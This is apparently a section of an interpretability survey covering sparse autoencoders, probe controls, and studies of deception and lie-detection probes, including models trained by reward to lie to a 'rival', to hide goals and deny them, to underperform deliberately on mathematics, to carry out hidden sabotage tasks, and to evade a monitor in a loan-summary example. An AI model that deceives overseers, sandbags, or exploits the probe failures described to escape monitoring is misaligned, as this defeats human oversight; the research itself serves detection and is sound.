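Steering a feature can also change more than the concept it is named after. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. By the standard measures, the autoencoders separated these properties well. Most features tracked only one property, but each property was spread over many features, and it took at least ten before adding more made little difference.

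The researchers then steered with one feature per property value, chosen for its effect on the output. They measured the change in every property with probes on the last layer, and summarised the result as selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\text{change in the intended property}|}{\sum |\text{changes in the other properties}|}$$

For the standard autoencoder on Gemma-2 2B, the ratio of intended to unintended change averaged 0.25, which means the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. The best feature reached 1.16, so a few concepts can be steered fairly cleanly. The average may be partly due to the strength of the intervention, since the researchers set each feature to five times its highest value in the training data.

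When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects. The side effects were therefore predictable, and the features didn't interfere with each other, but each still affected several properties. Turning up a feature that tracks only sentiment can also change the tense, and measuring what activates the feature would not reveal this.

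### Which training adds pressure from the answer?

Training an autoencoder only to reconstruct activations does not reward it for learning features that predict a label. Information about the answer enters through the activations, because the network was trained to produce answers. If the vector $h$ contains information about the coming word, the autoencoder has to reconstruct it along with everything else. Moving the autoencoder to an earlier layer can therefore reduce how much its features reflect the output, without changing the loss function.

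Some designs do add such pressure. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, introduced ClassifSAE, an autoencoder for models that sort texts into categories. A small classifier learns at the same time as the autoencoder and receives only a subset of the features, which later serve as the concepts. The loss has three parts:

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{sparse}}$$

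$L_{\text{class}}$ measures how badly the classifier predicts the category the language model chose. $L_{\text{sparse}}$ penalises features that are active in more than a set share of the texts (10% in the experiments).

This resembles joint training of a bottleneck, in that errors on the answer change the encoder. But a bottleneck's concept loss ties each feature to a chosen meaning, and ClassifSAE has no such loss. Reconstruction only weakly counteracts the pressure to predict the answer, since the features that the classifier doesn't receive can do most of the reconstruction. The classifier's features are also trained to predict the language model's output rather than the true label, so if the model puts a story in the wrong category, they are trained to predict the wrong category.

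Le Bail and colleagues compared 20 concepts from ClassifSAE with 20 from an ordinary autoencoder, for seven language models and four text collections. The table gives averages over the four collections for two of the models.

| | Pythia 1B, ordinary | Pythia 1B, ClassifSAE | Llama 8B, ordinary | Llama 8B, ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that change when an active concept is removed | 4.3% | 14.9% | 16.0% | 17.6% |
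| Similarity of the texts that activate a concept | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Share of texts in which a concept is active | 20.8% | 8.5% | 41.9% | 10.1% |

In the smaller models, ClassifSAE's concepts had clearly more influence on decisions. In the three largest, the difference was small, and in one case slightly negative. Texts that activated the same concept were more alike in every model.

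We can't tell from either result whether the concepts are output detectors. A feature that copied the chosen category would strongly influence the decision, and the texts that activated it would be similar because they belong to the same category. Le Bail and colleagues point out that the concepts did not collapse into one per category, but covered distinct topics such as "Tech-Corporations" and "Cybersecurity-Spam" in a collection of news stories. The sparsity penalty alone may explain this. The collection has four equally large categories, so a feature that covered a whole category would be active in a quarter of the texts, well over the 10% limit. Several narrower features can share a category and still follow the model's decision.

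A better test would hold the topic fixed, as with the tumours of equal grade. The model classifies some stories about technology companies as business and others as technology. If the value of "Tech-Corporations" is consistently higher for the stories classified as technology, even though both groups are equally about such companies, then that value partly reflects the model's decision.

Another option is to train the autoencoder end to end, on its effect on the network's final output. The rebuilt activations replace the originals, the remaining layers run as usual, and the loss compares the two outputs:

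$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid \hat h)\big) + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

Here $p$ is the network's probability for each possible output. This loss also contains no labels, but it changes which information is worth keeping. Suppose a vector records that a text is formal and that the next word is probably "hair", but the formality no longer affects the output. Ordinary training needs features for both, while end-to-end training can drop the formality without increasing the loss.

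Some of the remaining features can still describe the input. In an early layer, the output still depends on which words the text contains, so features for those words remain useful. In the last layers, hardly anything but the coming word affects the output, so end-to-end training would remove most of the information about the text that an ordinary autoencoder might have preserved.

### Frequent words take up the features

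Ordinary reconstruction has its own bias towards whatever is common in the training texts. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined a widely used autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They estimate that 35% to 45% of its features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. Many of these features therefore describe the last word or two of the input, even in layer 8 of the model's 12.

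They give two reasons. The last few tokens largely determine the vector at a given position, even in deeper layers, and some short sequences occur millions of times more often than others. Suppose a feature for the word "the" removes one unit of squared error from one token in 20, which lowers the average error by 0.05. A feature for a rare concept that removes ten units from one token in 100,000 lowers it by only 0.0001. With a limited number of features, training will favour the one for "the", even if an overseer wants to find the rare concept.

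Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to give the autoencoder a table with one learned vector per token, which it adds to the reconstruction:

$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

Here $t$ is the current token. The features no longer have to encode this token and can represent its context. The new autoencoders were about as accurate with roughly 25% fewer active features, and fewer than 5% of their features responded to any single token. For one design, the average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 in a blind rating of 20 features per autoencoder, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The sample is small, and the researchers call the ratings preliminary.

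In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

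When every direction was equally common, the fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each data point, recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variation. So recovery is possible in principle, but good reconstruction doesn't prove it.

### How much do the learned directions add?

Random concepts can work nearly as well as real ones in a bottleneck, and Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders behave similarly. They trained ordinary autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, each with 73,728 features, along with versions in which some parts stayed random. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

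| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder kept near its random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions on new texts | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version with restricted directions did almost as well on every measure. Its features even had plausible descriptions, such as expressions about future events and deadlines. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures don't prove that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

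But a decoder restricted to directions near a random start can still learn a great deal, and its encoder is not restricted at all. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. If that component points along a true feature, the direction's similarity to the feature is about 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

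The versions with a completely fixed part are a stricter test. With a fixed random decoder, the share of variation explained fell to 0.58, and the score for changing one fact fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. With a fixed random encoder, the two figures were 0.60 and 0.63, and only about 30% of the features had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate. Learning the directions clearly helps on these measures.

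Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a judgment of the method. They suggest that any new design should at least beat the partly random versions by a wide margin. The ablations by Hoang and colleagues offer some support for trained features, since removing the selected features did far more damage than removing randomly chosen ones. But they compared features within the same trained autoencoder, so a partly random autoencoder might have passed the same test.

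Fixing an autoencoder's decoder at random values hurt its performance least on detecting a concept with a single feature. At one sparsity setting, this autoencoder and a fully trained one both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of features, since some of the tens of thousands will match almost any concept by chance. A researcher who searches an autoencoder for a feature that activates on deceptive statements will therefore probably find one, whether or not the model uses it.

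## Does a truth probe read what the model knows or what it is expected to say?

Researchers fit truth probes to tell true statements from false ones, hoping to learn what a language model knows even when it says something else. They name a probe from the start, unlike a sparse autoencoder feature, but the name can still be wrong if the labels used to fit the probe match several properties.

### Decodable is not the same as used

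An older doubt was that a flexible probe can learn a task by itself, so its success may show nothing about the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a language model of the time, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. ELMo can't have learned tags that the researchers made up afterwards, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

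| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the second can learn almost any labelling of the words. The control also affected the comparison of ELMo's layers. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

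*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so a probe does best by pure memorisation. Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes.

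A selective probe still shows only that information is available. To find out whether a network uses it, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information and measured the damage. They fitted a linear probe for a property of the text and deleted the direction it relied on. For a direction $w$ of length 1, the deletion is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

which makes $w \cdot h'$ zero for every input. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. Deleting any direction can do harm, so they also deleted the same number of random ones for comparison.

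The network was BERT, which predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common answer | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | After random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
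| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could detect where phrases start, but deleting that information did no damage, so BERT wasn't using it at that point in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest BERT may have used it in an earlier layer. Deleting the part of speech did far more damage than random deletions. The last row is hard to interpret, because deleting 738 random directions did almost as much damage. Across six properties, probe accuracy had practically no correlation with the damage, although six points are too few to rule out a moderate one.

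*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that this way of deleting information is imprecise. In two of three cases, random deletions did more damage than the targeted ones. Two newer methods passed the same test. The result for phrase starts probably still holds, because deleting too much should have increased the damage, and there was none.

### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

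Neither test can show that a probe's labels have a second meaning. A linear probe could be selective and read information that the model uses, yet still detect something other than what its name suggests. Jayabahu studied this problem in September 2026 with the game introduced earlier, in which a language model should tell an ally the true value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite.

The system prompt states the bit, for example by saying that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. In the main version, the model has to answer with one of two letters, and the prompt says which letter stands for which value. The letters change from trial to trial. Jayabahu records four labels for each trial. If the bit is 1, and the code is L for 0 and K for 1, they are:

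| Label | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Expected answer | 1 | 0 |
| Expected letter | K | L |
| Model's answer | depends on the model | depends on the model |

A designer who wants a truth probe might train it on ally trials, where the model is supposed to be honest. But on every ally trial the expected answer is the true bit, so fitting a probe to the truth and fitting one to the expected answer produce the same probe. Testing it on more ally trials can't show which of the two it detects, because the labels match there too.

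Rival trials do separate the labels, because the expected answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Let $s_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial with a true bit of 1, and $s_0$ its score on one with a true bit of 0. As a truth detector, the probe has an AUROC of

$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac12 P(s_1 = s_0)$$

As a detector of the expected answer, the same probe should give the higher score to the trial whose true bit is 0:

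$$A_{\text{expected}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac12 P(s_1 = s_0)$$

One score must be higher or the two must be equal, so the three probabilities add up to 1, and

$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{expected}} = 1$$

Suppose a probe scores two trials with a true bit of 1 at 0.2 and 0.6, and two with a true bit of 0 at 0.5 and 0.9. A truth detector should score the first two trials higher, but of the four pairs with one trial from each group, only 0.6 and 0.5 are in that order. The probe's AUROC for the true bit is therefore 0.25, and its AUROC for the expected answer is 0.75.

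A truth probe that scores far below chance on rival trials is therefore, by definition, a good detector of the expected answer. Someone who saw only the low truth score might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

### Fitting the probe on both kinds of trial

Jayabahu's remedy is to fit the probe on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label. The truth and the expected answer disagree on about half of these examples, so a probe that follows the expected answer makes errors during fitting. The changing letters also keep the probe from relying on a particular symbol.

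The main test used Gemma-2-9B, trained by reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for lying to a rival, and lost points for doing the opposite. After training, it lied on every rival trial. The table shows how well probes on the last layer, applied just before the answer, identified the true bit on rival trials. "Instructed" models had no such training and lied because the system prompt told them to.

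| Model | Lies to rivals | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, reward-trained (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

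In the first four rows, the probe fitted on ally trials is an output detector, although it is labeled "truth". The reward-trained Gemma never errs with rivals, so its probe could be tracking either the expected answer or the model's own answer. The last column shows that the true bit is still present in the activations.

Reversing the ally-fitted probe would also rank the rival trials correctly, but it would get the ally trials wrong, so the probe fitted on both kinds of trial must work differently. The true bit equals the expected answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of the expected answer and the user's role can produce that pattern. The activations must therefore contain other information, such as a copy of the bit.

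In the models whose probes inverted, ally-fitted probes still detected the truth perfectly in some earlier layers. In one Gemma run, the AUROC fell to 0.354 by layer 26 and 0.008 by layer 27, and it was zero from layer 29 through the last layer, 42. Sparse autoencoder features in later layers show a similar shift towards the output.

### When the probe does not invert

The last two models in the table had learned to give every rival the same bit. That bit is false about half the time, so the overall lying rate makes these models look like occasional liars. For them, too, the expected answer to a rival was the opposite of the truth, so a probe that followed the expected answer should have inverted, but the probes detected the truth fairly well. This may be because late-layer probes invert when the model is preparing the opposite answer, which these two models weren't doing.

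Partial deception doesn't have a simple effect either. During one Llama model's training, the ally-fitted probe still ranked the truth perfectly when the model was lying to rivals on 53% of trials. In three such runs, the AUROC first dropped below 1.000 when the lying rate was between 94% and 99%. The probe didn't invert on an instructed Mistral model that lied on every rival trial (AUROC 0.970), but that model told allies the truth only 53% of the time. The probe inverted (AUROC 0.056 or less) in every model Jayabahu recorded that told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time. But it also inverted in the instructed Gemma at a lying rate of only 80%.

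Comparing models or prompts also requires deciding whether to fit a new probe for each one. Jayabahu gave Llama 8B differently worded instructions about rivals, leaving its weights unchanged. For 14 wordings, new probes fitted on ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A "frozen" probe, fitted once on a reference wording, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials, although both had been perfect on held-out ally trials. Someone who looked only at the new probes might have concluded that the wording changed how the model represents the truth.

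A frozen probe is sometimes the worse choice. When Jayabahu applied one fitted on both kinds of trial to a task in which Gemma had to work out the bit, the probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while newly fitted probes reached 1.000.

### What a single-letter game can show

In the main comparison, the probes fitted on both kinds of trial used 700 examples, while those fitted only on ally trials used about 350. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. But a shortage of data is unlikely to explain an AUROC of 0.006, because it would normally push the result towards 0.5.

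A more serious limit is that the bit appears in the prompt, so the successful probe may read a copy of the prompt that persists into the last layer rather than anything the model concluded. Jayabahu therefore also had models infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In an instructed Gemma, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe read a result the model had computed. But in this version models lied less reliably, and reinforcement learning never produced one that told allies the truth and lied to rivals. The most striking result, an almost perfectly inverted probe on a consistent liar, has therefore been shown only for bits stated in the prompt.

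The answers are also a single letter or digit, and Jayabahu has not tested the remedy on longer deceptive texts. The remedy requires labelled examples of deception, which an overseer wouldn't have for a model that has never been caught deceiving.

Finally, a probe may be able to decode the truth bit even if the model doesn't use it. Jayabahu added the successful probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma, and at most 2 in 1,000 answers became truthful. In an instructed model, where the true bit was 1, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged from 37% to 52% with this direction and from 16% to 93% with the ally-fitted direction. The ally-fitted direction was worse at predicting the truth but had more influence on the answer, as one would expect if it represented the answer. This evidence is weak, though, because the intervention added the same amount on every trial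 and may just have favoured one answer.

### What instruction-trained probes detect

Many deception probes use examples of deceptive contexts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a design in 2025 in which the researcher writes the same factual statement as the model's response twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to predict which instruction preceded the statement.

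Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B to see which design choices mattered (*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, February 2026). The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. They conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement.

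The second half of that conclusion is well supported. The statements are the same under both instructions, and the researchers leave out the last five tokens so the probe can't use how a statement ends. But the probe may not be detecting intent, because one that detected only an instruction to deceive somewhere in the prompt would do just as well in training. Jayabahu built a version in which the inserted replies stated no value, so none could be a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.989, though the range was 0.66 to 0.95 when both the wordings and the game trials were new.

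On ten datasets of deceptive answers, Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best instruction pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is somewhat optimistic because the choice used the test results. The hardest dataset pressures models to contradict facts they know. The standard probe scored 0.374 there, and a pair of instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the 0.374, and the experiment wasn't designed to test whether it does.

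The information seems to be present, since probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar gap with probes trained on role-playing scenarios. Such a probe detected false reports about insider trading with an AUROC of 0.706. Yoo and Skapars then had a language model describe the main directions in the training data and pick those likely to apply elsewhere. A probe restricted to these directions reached 0.881. For deliberate underperformance on tests, the gain was smaller, from 0.606 to 0.662. The directions the original probe relied on most seemed to represent details of the role-playing scenarios.

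### Truth set against obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested directly whether lie probes follow the expected answer. They collected published designs and created questions on which truth and obedience conflict. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible replies are "(13)" and "[11]". The correct answer breaks the instruction, and the incorrect one follows it.

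In another test, Llama 3.3 70B answered as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers first measured how well probes separated true answers by the ordinary assistant from false answers by the character. They then placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, so the prompt no longer indicated which answers were true. This table gives AUROCs for three earlier probes and a new one.

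| Training examples | Characters, different prompts | Characters, same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance in the last column, ranking the obedient answer as the true one. The exception scored below chance on two of the researchers' other tests. This setting is closer to ordinary use than Jayabahu's game, and it shows the same confusion between what is true and what the model is supposed to say.

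The new probe is also trained on questions where the system prompt instructs the model to answer wrongly. The researchers include both the right and the wrong reply and label each by its truth. Training therefore includes cases where the true answer is not the expected one, as in Jayabahu's fitting on both kinds of trial. The perfect score in the last column is unsurprising because the new examples were designed to separate these two properties. The scores on the characters are better evidence because no characters appeared in training.

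*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is rather than whether it is true. Whether a probe does this seems to depend on its training data. When von Klinski and colleagues made the false answer more likely than the true one, two probes trained on plain statements still scored 0.982 and 1.000, while the first probe in the table scored 0.399.

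A probe can pass these tests and still fail elsewhere. In Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three conflict tests but scored only 0.171 on characters with the same prompt.

### Identical denials, one of them a lie

The most favourable results come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources to train deception probes. Most of the false statements contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so the researchers could label them without knowing what a particular model believes.

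Much of the dataset is designed to separate whether a reply is a lie from other things a probe might detect instead. After an answer, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" and the model replies yes or no. If the answer was honest, "yes" is true and "no" is a lie, and if it was dishonest, the reverse holds. The dataset includes all four combinations. To succeed, a probe has to combine the reply with the honesty of the first answer, because neither alone shows whether the reply is a lie. The probe could still be detecting something else, such as whether a reply is the one the situation calls for.

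The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that carried out a hidden side task during ordinary work. The best probes detected the sabotage with AUROCs of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the agents' actions as text. The difference was larger when false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless steps. At that limit, the best probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3.

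The agents were instructed to pursue the side task, so the probe could be detecting those instructions. The test partly rules this out, because the harmless steps include the ones these agents took before they started on the side task. The instructions were already in the prompt then, so a probe that detected only the instructions would have raised false alarms on those steps.

In a second set of tests, two models deny having the same hidden goal, but one has it and is lying, while the other is telling the truth. With the models' reasoning removed, their transcripts look alike, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. For five of eight models with hidden goals, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997.

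However, a much simpler method did about as well. It asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", regardless of which answer the model would give. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this self-report and 0.908 for the probe. So the model's internal numbers contain evidence of the lie that the text lacks, but the probe may be detecting the model's inclination to admit the lie. That may be good enough for lie detection, since a lie depends on what the model believes, but in a probe of objective correctness it would be the confusion with self-judgement that Lu described.

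Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had got much worse results in June, in *Did you lie?*, with seven of the same eight kinds of hidden behaviour. They had trained the models to lie about the behaviour and checked in the models' written reasoning that they knew the truth. An instruction-trained probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 on models that lied because of a prompt and 0.75 on models trained to lie. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

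The later study suggests that more varied data and larger probes can recover much of this loss. The two studies' results also differ partly because they measure success differently. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but balanced accuracy drops when a threshold chosen on other texts doesn't suit the ones being tested.

Hollinsworth and colleagues report two failures that more data may not fix. They trained one model to recommend a particular company to business customers and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials, with 2% false alarms. When the prompt said the user had a free account, the model behaved normally and also denied the goal, and the probe flagged only 2% of those denials. The second failure involved a model trained to underperform at mathematics, on which the probe's AUROC was 0.63. This rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the underperformance.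 The researchers suspect that without such an example the model may not believe it has the hidden goal. If so, the probe correctly classified its denial as honest, and the label was wrong.

### Which examples are really deception?

That explanation is plausible but hard to test. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (November 2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

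It is difficult to tell whether a model is acting strategically or from habit. In one example, a model that summarises loan applications was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have been planning to evade the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of using harsher wording for some nationalities. Its output is the same in both cases, but a probe for deceptive planning should respond only if the model was planning to evade the monitor.

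Role-play causes another ambiguity. In one benchmark scenario, the model plays a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and racing heart, as if it were writing fiction. The benchmark would count the reply as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt, but it's unclear whether the model was trying to deceive anyone.

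A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think Gemini's belief about its identity had changed, so it may not have been lying when it called itself Qwen. In the fictional scenarios, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always worked.

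Both Cooney and colleagues and Hollinsworth and colleagues take labels from the model's written reasoning. This is a partial solution, because it works only for deception that the model writes down somewhere. A probe tested on these cases may fail on a model that deceives without writing it down, and the labels can't reveal that failure. The favourable results are therefore good evidence about instructed sabotage and trained denials, but weaker evidence about deception that a model develops by itself.

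### What a probe study should report

The most informative figure is how often the intended label and its main rival disagree in the training and test data. For probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions, Jayabahu gives a formula for how often "the model had instructions to deceive" and "the model lied" agree, provided that both instructions are equally common and lying is what the deceptive one asks for:

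$$\gamma = \tfrac12\big[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

Here $d$ is the share of trials on which the model lies under each instruction. One Llama model lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed 78.5% of the time ($\gamma = 0.785$). If a model is perfectly obedient, the labels always agree ($\gamma = 1$), and no amount of data can separate the two. To get 25 trials on which the labels disagree, a study needs about 500 trials at $\gamma = 0.95$ and 2,500 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The study should report the probe's results on those trials separately from its overall score.

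Lying rates also need to be reported separately for each true answer. Otherwise, a model that outputs "1" to every rival appears to lie half the time.

A probe should be compared with simpler ways of getting the same information. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) measures how well a label can be predicted from the activations and from the answer itself, and treats only the difference as knowledge the answer conceals. In its test on a small Qwen model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for counting shared words and 0.642 for a separate model that read only the text. The self-report in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests is another baseline, and it is hard to beat.

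AUROC is not enough to judge a probe meant to raise alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when false alarms were limited to 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%. Even at 1%, about 40% of honest runs with 50 turns would have at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent.

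The threshold should come from data other than the test set, and other researchers should be able to check the calculation. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught at a 1% false alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

Studies that compare models, prompts or stages of training should report results for both a frozen probe and newly fitted ones, with the spread across repeated runs. In one of Jayabahu's tests, the probe's AUROC was 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531 in three runs of the same instructed model, so a single run could have made the probe look either inverted or at chance.

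Finally, showing that the model uses what the probe reads requires an intervention. Deleting the probe's direction should change the model's behaviour more than deleting a random one, and the study should confirm that the deletion worked. In some of Jayabahu's tests, deleting the truth direction changed nothing, but the bit could still be decoded afterwards, so the result did not show whether the model had been using it.

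## What happens when a language model is trained with a concept layer inside it?

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in language models whose training didn't require any. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, instead put a layer of named concepts into Steerling-8B before training it. The company released the 8-billion-parameter model in February 2026 with a short announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), and Madsen and colleagues described the training in full that August.

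Steerling is a diffusion model. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in, beginning with the one it is most confident about, so it doesn't write strictly from left to right. During training, it receives text with some tokens masked and learns to restore them.

### Three parts of one vector

At each position, Steerling's layers produce a vector $h$. An ordinary language model converts this vector directly into a score for every possible word. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

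$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, comes from $n = 33{,}732$ known concepts, which Guide Labs named before training. Each has a direction $K_i$. A small network called the known head uses $h$ to compute an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 for each concept, and $\hat k$ is the sum of the directions weighted by their activations. The second part, $\hat u$, combines the activations $u_j$ and directions $U_j$ of 101,196 unknown concepts in the same way. The model learns these concepts itself, without labels. The third part is the residual, $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$.

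The last layer is linear, so the score for a word $y$ with weights $W_y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Each term in the first sum is one known concept's contribution to the word. The finished model keeps only the 32 strongest known and 128 strongest unknown concepts at each position, so a person has at most 160 contributions to inspect.

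Suppose $h = (3, 1)$ and the weights for the word "goal" are $(2, 1)$, which gives a score of 7. The concept "sports" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and an activation of 0.9.

| Part | Vector | Contribution to "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept "sports" | (0.9, 0) | 1.8 |
| Unknown concepts | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 |
| Residual | (0.6, 0.5) | 1.7 |
| Sum | (3, 1) | 7.0 |

If someone lowers the activation of "sports" from 0.9 to 0.4 and leaves the other parts alone, the score for "goal" falls by exactly 1.0. This effect doesn't have to be estimated, which is an advantage over a probe.

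But the sum would be just as exact if the direction were meaningless. If the direction for "sports" were $(0, 1)$, its contribution would be 0.9, the residual's would rise to 2.6, and the total would still be 7.0. The residual makes up any difference, so $\bar h$ always equals $h$ when all three parts are present.

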